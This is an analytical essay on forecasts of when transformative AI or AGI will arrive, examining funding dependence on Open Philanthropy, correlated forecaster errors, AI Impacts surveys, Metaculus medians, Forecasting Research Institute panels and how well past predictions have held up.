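| Left out | Chance of TAI by 2050 |
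|---|---|
| **Models** | |
| Nothing | 29% |
| Biological anchors | 11% |
| Semi-informative priors | 36% |
| Both | 10% |
| **Judgements** | |
| Nothing | 57% |
| Cotra | 57% |
| Karnofsky | 59% |
| Both | 59% |

The average of the models depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, but the first four rows suggest that this dependence comes from one report, biological anchors. Removing it alone has almost the same effect as removing both of the foundation's reports. Davidson's report, semi-informative priors, lowers the average, so removing only that report would give a higher probability than Epoch's. This disagreement suggests that the foundation did not steer its reports toward the same date.

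Nearly three quarters of the remaining weight is on the phase transitions model, which is based on only two past transitions, so the 10% is not a better estimate that the foundation's influence had hidden. The calculation shows how few other models had significant weight in 2023.

The judgements look much sturdier, since removing the foundation's two staff members barely changes the result. But removing Cotra's number doesn't remove any influence her model had on the remaining forecasters who knew of it. Suppose three forecasters would each have given TAI a 40% chance on their own, but moved halfway to Cotra's 60% after reading her report. The average without Cotra's number would be 50%, although it would have been 40% without her influence.

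AI Impacts and Metaculus were both receiving money from Open Philanthropy by 2022. If a strict reader excluded them along with the two staff members, only Samotsvety would remain. Its figure for 2050 is 60%, so the probability would hardly change, but it would come from only eight people.

### How many sources five sources make

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much dependent estimates are worth. Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable, so that each one's error has the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts cuts the variance to σ²/n. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, the variance of the average is instead

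σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × correlation] / n

An average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 (5/3) independent sources. The table shows how this number changes with the correlation and how little adding more sources of the same kind helps.

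| Correlation between errors | Five sources count as | Twenty sources count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.3 |

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is equivalent to fewer than two independent forecasts. If each forecast typically misses by 15 years, the average of five independent forecasts would typically miss by about 7 years, while the average of five with a correlation of 0.5 would miss by about 12. Agreement among five forecasts with that correlation is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

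The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The formula uses the correlation between the forecasters' errors, which nobody can calculate until TAI arrives. Similar dates aren't enough to estimate it, because accurate forecasters would also give similar dates. The formula also treats all sources as equally reliable and gives them equal weight, whereas Epoch gave Samotsvety five times the weight of the survey. With Epoch's weights, the five judgements would count as about 3.8 sources even if their errors were uncorrelated, and as about 1.6 if the correlation were 0.5.

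The errors of the groups that Todd compared are probably correlated. The surveyed researchers have already underestimated progress in coding, and the superforecasters have underestimated progress in computing power. These two groups have different training and probably few members in common, but they could have made similar mistakes without copying each other, because both may have shared the common expectation that things would change slowly.

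Forecasters can also share an assumption about how AI will develop. Qureshi observed in *Timelines to Transformative AI* that common assumptions about scaling, the practice of training larger models with more computation, influence many of the forecasts she collected. If scaling stops working, most of those forecasts will be wrong for the same reason, whoever funded them. Including forecasters who doubt that scaling is enough would help.

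### Too early or too late

Even if the errors are correlated, a reader can't tell from that which way to adjust the dates, and critics of this circle disagree about the direction. A reader of Qureshi's list suspected that sceptics seldom give numbers. If so, a collection of dates will be too early.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the opposite charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He argued that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, expected AI far too late. He said these beliefs controlled the foundation's funding and that it promoted them publicly at the expense of better ones. His main example was Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was about thirty years away. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI even later. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that her report represented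 the foundation's view and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to follow it.

He thought the staff had failed to notice how hard it is to form beliefs that don't depend on "what plays well with our funders and friends", not that they were dishonest. He said he would change his mind if shown that, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding or the foundation had put its reputation behind their view. He did not count private discussions, polite tolerance of dissent, or the foundation's published estimate of a 10% chance by 2036, which he compared to an expert on a sinking ship conceding a 10% chance that it might sink within a week.

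The published dates partly fit his account. Karnofsky's median of 2060 was ten years later than Cotra's, and Davidson's central estimate of the probability stayed below 50% through the end of this century.

The replies included evidence about what people in Oxford believed privately. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said that many people in 2017 expected AI within 10 to 20 years, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff. He had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than the date in Cotra's report. Ord then shared the results of an exercise he had run in 2017, in which eight well-known FHI staff each drew a curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others'. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

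Ord's list is good evidence against the claim that Oxford had settled on late dates, since six of the eight medians were 2035 or earlier. It is weaker evidence against the charge about money, because none of the eight was making Open Philanthropy's grants. Another participant had the impression that most of the foundation's spending on AI safety had aimed at scenarios in which AI came within thirty years. This bears directly on the charge, but it is a recollection, not a count of grants. It is consistent with Karnofsky's 2016 case for making AI a priority, which was based on the chance of TAI within twenty years rather than on a median.

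Four of the eight medians in the exercise fall in 2034 or 2035. The staff couldn't see one another's curves, but they worked in the same institute and had presumably discussed the subject for years, so their forecasts may not be independent. None of these dates appeared in the reviews of the time. A reviewer who collects only published forecasts will find mostly the views of people with the time to write long reports, many of whom worked at one foundation.

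Other replies questioned whether the dates were wrong. A commenter called titotal pointed out that nobody knows yet, since AGI has not arrived. Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch researcher, noted that Cotra had defined TAI very demandingly, as AI that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. He still considered a median of around 2050 reasonable for that, and his own was about 2045. Yudkowsky's post gives Cotra's median as a date for AGI, which on most definitions would come earlier than her TAI. That weakens his example, but not his complaint about how the foundation used her forecast.

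Yudkowsky is also an interested party, since MIRI had sought funding from Open Philanthropy. But the same caution applies to those who replied, several of whom were defending their own circle.

### What the foundation can say in its defence

Open Philanthropy took some of the steps a funder can take to address this problem. Outside experts reviewed its main reports, although some of Cotra's reviewers were close to the subject. Karnofsky told his readers that many of the reports in his table came from Open Philanthropy and that he was its co-chief executive. The foundation published its grants, so anyone can add them up. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI. Readers can use the disclosures to discount the forecasts, but independent forecasts are still missing.

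The best argument for the reviews' independence is that people the foundation employed or funded reached very different dates. Cotra's model gives a 47% chance of TAI by 2050, and Davidson's gives 11%. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had a median of 2081, while Metaculus users had a median of 2031 in January 2025. These forecasts were made in different years and for different milestones, but they would not vary this much if the foundation had pressed its grantees towards one answer.

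Karnofsky, Epoch and Roser arrived at fairly similar dates largely because they drew on many of the same surveys and forecasters. When one foundation funded people who used different methods, their dates were as much as fifty years apart, which weakens the case that the reviews agree.

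## How the headline dates moved, and why

The reviews' headline dates, read in order of publication, might suggest that forecasters now expect AGI decades sooner than they did in 2016. The table lists each date with the milestone it refers to and the method used to estimate it.

| Review | Published | Milestone | How the reviewer reached the headline | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 2015, revised 2016 | HLMI | One person's judgement | 70% interval of 10 to 120 years |
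| Karnofsky | 2016 | TAI | One person's judgement | At least 10% within 20 years |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | PASTA, a form of TAI | One person's judgement | About 50% by 2060 |
| Epoch AI, models | 2023 | TAI | Weighted linear average | Median of 2089 |
| Epoch AI, judgements | 2023 | TAI or AGI | Weighted geometric mean of odds | Median of 2045 |
| Roser | 2023 | Human-level AI | Forecasts side by side | Most give 50% within 50 years |
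| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | AGI, by several definitions | Comparison in words | Before 2030 is a realistic possibility |

The headline dates measure different things. Epoch published two headline dates that were 44 years apart in the same document. Between 2021 and 2025 the headline seems to move 30 years earlier, from 2060 to 2030, but Karnofsky's date was for a 50% chance, while Todd was describing what experts consider realistic, with a table of 25% dates. A straight line between Karnofsky's 10% by 2036 and his 50% by 2060 puts his 25% date at about 2045. If both reviewers had given 25% dates, about half of the apparent change would disappear.

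Only Karnofsky's two reviews share both an author and roughly the same milestone, and their forecasts hardly differ. In 2016 he gave TAI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and in 2021 he gave it more than 10%. Five years had passed without TAI, so keeping the figure was a slight move towards an earlier arrival. A 10% chance spread evenly over the twenty years would have fallen to about 8% by 2021. Both figures are lower limits, though, so his actual estimate could have moved either way.

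To see whether opinion changed, one has to follow a single source that keeps asking the same question.

### Four surveys with the same questions

AI Impacts' surveys come closest to this. The third survey kept almost all the questions from 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table shows the number of years from each survey to its 50% date.

| Survey | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
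|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and by five years between 2023 and 2024. The obvious explanation for the 13-year jump is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

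The forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 because opinion changed in the field, or at least in the part of it that answers surveys. In 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, respondents asked for a number of years gave a combined wait of 29 years, and those asked for probabilities gave 46. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. Both fell by 12 years, so a different mix of question formats can't explain the change. A few people changing their minds probably doesn't explain it either, because each survey reaches mostly new people. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander counted only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 who had also answered in 2016.

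Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 26 years later while the HLMI date stood still. Since 2022 both have moved earlier, FAOL by 66 years. For the 2016 FAOL date, the table uses the 2138 that Alexander gives, though some sources give 2136.

Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers to both questions and got 2073. Comparing that with the published 2022 figure of 2060, which came from a different method of analysis, would wrongly suggest that researchers had become more sceptical. Their dates for both milestones had in fact moved much earlier that year.

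### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus has kept a question on AGI open for years, and its users can change their forecasts at any time. These are the medians that reviewers recorded for the harder of its two main questions, the one with the robotics condition:

| Reading | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2022 | 2039 | 17 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17–18 |
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
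| End of 2025 | November 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

The first reading is from Epoch's review, the second from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and the last from Metaculus's list of questions. Metaculus users moved their forecast modestly later during 2025, and by July 2026 they had reversed about half of that change.

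The earlier swings were much larger. The easier question asks about an AI that can pass a school exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games as well as pass a Turing test. Its forecast started at 2055. Alexander describes users cutting about 20 years from the forecast after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, adding most of them back for no clear reason, and then cutting even more around April 2022. Commenters on the site attributed the 2022 drop to Google's paper on PaLM, a language model that worked much like GPT-3 but used more computation and was correspondingly better. In May DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected the date.

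Metaculus users and AI researchers changed their minds at different times. AI Impacts ran its second survey in the summer of 2022, after both papers, and its respondents still said 2060. The researchers' forecasts changed only after ChatGPT. One Metaculus user defended the site's earlier change by saying that the PaLM results, though predictable, had removed uncertainty about whether the gains from more computation would continue. A highly ranked user answered that the site's forecast had been badly out of line with progress before the drop and perhaps still was.

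Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought that news often changes forecasts indirectly. A striking result prompts people to return to a forecast they have neglected, and they revise it because they think harder about it, not because of the result itself. He had not touched his own forecast on the question for about two years before revising it that spring. If many users behave this way, a sudden drop in the median may partly reflect years of evidence they had not yet considered.

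The group of users also changed. Epoch recorded 314 forecasters in October 2022, and 80,000 Hours counted nearly 2,000 responses by early 2026. New users may have expected AGI sooner than the first 314 did, so readers can't tell from the published median whether the original users also changed their views.

### When the question changes too

Cotra's median went from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022. Alexander counts the shift as 12 years instead of 10 because he starts from her model's output of 2052. Of her four reasons, he attributes roughly one and a half to language models being more impressive than she had expected, one and a half to corrections to her model, such as the price of computing, and one to her lowering the bar for TAI. Lowering the bar changes what is being forecast, so it brings the date forward even if nothing else changes. Without knowing how many years each reason contributed,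 we can't tell how much sooner she expected AI of the kind she had in mind in 2020.

Superforecasters have answered two sets of questions from FRI, in 2022 and 2026. The first set was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Todd used in his comparison. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Afterwards FRI sent them a follow-up survey, which had no prizes or discussion.

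| What FRI asked about | When | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that passes four tests | Tournament | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Tournament | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | 46% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| AI that can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much | Follow-up | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year | Follow-up | 4% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

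Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that AI would pass the four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Some of the gap may come from who replied, since between 27 and 34 of them answered the tournament questions and 78 answered the follow-up. Even so, changing the milestone seems to have shifted forecasts more within a few months than news about AI has shifted most forecasts in several years.

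The table also corrects the superforecasters' median, which a reader of Todd's work gave as 2081. Hadshar gives 2060 for the question on which Todd's 25% date of 2047 or 2048 seems to rest. The 2081 figure is nearer to their forecast about Bostrom, which would reach 50% in the late 2070s if it rose in a straight line between the two published points. A median of 2060 puts the superforecasters about twenty years closer to the other groups Todd compared. Todd also says that the superforecasters used the Metaculus definition. Three of their four tests do resemble it, but their fourth was learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whereas the Metaculus one was handling objects with a robot.

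### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen if it did.

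The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than ordinary medians. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

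The superforecasters' date moved from 2060 to 2047, or to somewhere in the 2050s without the condition, even though the new test seems harder than the one in 2022. That suggests they now expect capable AI sooner. The experts' date moved from 2046 to 2050, but that doesn't necessarily mean they expect it later, because only about two dozen experts answered in 2022, the 2026 panel is a different group, and the new definition requires far more than a chat program that passes exams.

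Another FRI question shows which impression is right. It is the cleanest evidence on the panel's views because the same 264 people answered it in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. Most people's forecasts changed little, and 11% of people moved down by more than a level.

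The answers also show that the experts connect AGI and TAI only loosely. Levels 9 and 10 are close to Karnofsky's rough definition of TAI, and on average the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching one of them by 2040. Their conditional 25% date for AGI was 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by then. Either many of them expect AI to transform society before it meets FRI's test for AGI, or they didn't compare the two answers.

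### Does AGI always stay the same distance away?

Muehlhauser noticed in 2015 that the median forecast seemed to move a year later every year. Alexander calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who remarked that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Muehlhauser's explanation is that people choose such dates when they have no real idea, and Alexander adds that nobody is likely to check them during the forecaster's career.

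The law is easy to test on a fixed series. If people always give the same waiting time, the predicted date moves one year later each year, whereas it doesn't move if they stick to one date.

| Series | Period | Change in date | Change per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, median of 32 tasks | 2016–2022 | 3 years later | +0.5 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016–2022 | 1 year earlier | −0.2 |
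| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2022–2024 | 18 years earlier | −9 |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2022 – January 2025 | 9 years earlier | −4 |
| Metaculus, harder question | January 2025 – July 2026 | 15 months later | +0.8 |
| Metaculus, easier question | October 2022 – July 2026 | None (2028 both times) | 0 |

Platt's Law predicts +1 in every row, meaning that the forecast date moves one year later each year. It fails for HLMI, where the wait shrank from 45 years to 18 over eight years, and for Metaculus before 2025. It nearly holds for Metaculus over the eighteen months to July 2026, but users were responding to events rather than repeating a habitual number. They moved the date more than two years later during 2025, when they thought progress was disappointing, and about a year earlier in 2026.

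The 32 tasks in the first row are specific achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and the law is only partly right about them. The forecast date for the median task moved three years later over six years. The mean date moved only one year later, because respondents brought three difficult tasks forward by 14 to 29 years, including proving publishable theorems and writing a bestseller. Alexander suggests that respondents chose waiting times to match how hard a task sounded, about three years for easy tasks, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. That would explain why the same kind of people did well in 2016 and badly in 2022.

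### Predictions that have come due

The 2016 respondents' forecasts looked impressive. By Alexander's count, AI reached six milestones before their median date and missed the median date for six others, and only one outcome fell outside the 90% range. They correctly expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023.

AI achieved nine tasks in the 2022 survey before the median predicted date and none after it. Respondents predicted future dates for three tasks that AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to play poker at the level of a World Series champion in 2027, but the AI Pluribus had done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. Respondents also ranked the tasks poorly, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between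 the expected and actual order.

The nine-to-nil score exaggerates the failure. Every median date from the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so by June 2023 no forecast could yet have proved too early. A fairer measure is the number of tasks AI achieved so soon that respondents had given it less than a 10% chance. A well-calibrated group should see about three such surprises among 32 tasks over the whole period, but there had already been eight. Five of the eight came from one product, so they are closer to one large misjudgement about language models than to five separate errors.

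One of the tasks was writing simple Python programs, which Todd used as his example of pessimism. Alexander gives different dates, saying that respondents in 2022 expected AI to do this in 2025 and that AI did it in 2021. In both accounts, the respondents' forecasts were too late.

Forecasters with prizes to win did somewhat better. In 2019, Open Philanthropy paid for a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with 111 questions about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures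 such as the value of technology companies, though that result could be due to chance.

The crowd only narrowly beat a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. About 70% of its forecasts beat this baseline, and its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site. Prieto found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year. He also doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. Some computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and six-month paper counts depend heavily on conference deadlines.

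The superforecasters of 2022 badly underestimated at least one AI advance. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has had similar trouble forecasting benchmark scores. It expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but a system had already scored 33% when the institute published the forecast in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

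In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, as METR measures it, that any AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already made nearly all the progress that experts had expected by December.

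In the same panel, experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that level of reliability by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings beyond Mythos's result. Even if each doubling took six months, about half as fast as the UK's Government Office for Science reported for METR's 50% measure, a model would reach eight hours around the beginning of 2027. For the experts' date to be right, progress on METR's tasks would have to slow a great deal.

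### From near misses to distant dates

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but in the Metaculus tournament they overestimated some of the wider activity around AI. The underestimates suggest that long-range dates for HLMI, which is about what machines can do, are too late. They are weaker evidence about dates for transformative AI on Karnofsky's rough definition, which also requires society to change.

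The size of the errors in researchers' short-term forecasts doesn't carry over to their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). ChatGPT met five milestones three months after researchers had predicted they were at least four years away, so those forecast waits were at least sixteen times too long. If their 38-year wait for HLMI had been too long by the same factor, machines would have outdone people at every task by about the end of 2024, which didn't happen. The five milestones all required fluent language, and one advance met them together, whereas HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest tasks.

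The errors do show that the forecasters were too sure of themselves. A person who gave a 2% or 9% chance to something that happened within three years should probably put more probability on early dates in other forecasts too, including those for AGI. This doesn't have to move the median, because a forecaster can put more probability on both the next ten years and the next century, and less on the years between.

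Alexander warns against adjusting other people's forecasts on a hunch that they are biased, because the forecasters have usually thought about their biases for longer than the reader. This is sensible when the reader only suspects, for example, that AI enthusiasts exaggerate. It is less persuasive for benchmark forecasts, where several groups have now made the same measurable error.

Short-term accuracy doesn't settle much either. The forecasters Wiblin called about right on the 2025 benchmarks also expected the public to care more about AI than it did, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on a year of benchmarks gives them some credibility on the pace of progress, but the date also depends on what AI must achieve beyond the benchmarks, which the survey didn't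 test.

A short-range error matters most when the forecast is an input to a long-range one. FRI took the superforecasters' predictions about the cost of computing and spending on training, and put them into Cotra's biological anchors model without changing her estimates of how much computation TAI needs. The chance that developers could afford enough computation for TAI came out as follows:

| By | Cotra's inputs, 2020 | Superforecasters' inputs, 2022 |
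|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The whole difference comes from quantities that people can check within a few years. 80,000 Hours reports that some of the superforecasters' predictions about training computation have already proved wrong. Correcting them should move the right-hand column towards Cotra's, which would raise the chance of TAI by 2050 for anyone who accepts the rest of her model. But 80,000 Hours doesn't say which predictions failed or by how much, so the size of the correction is unknown.
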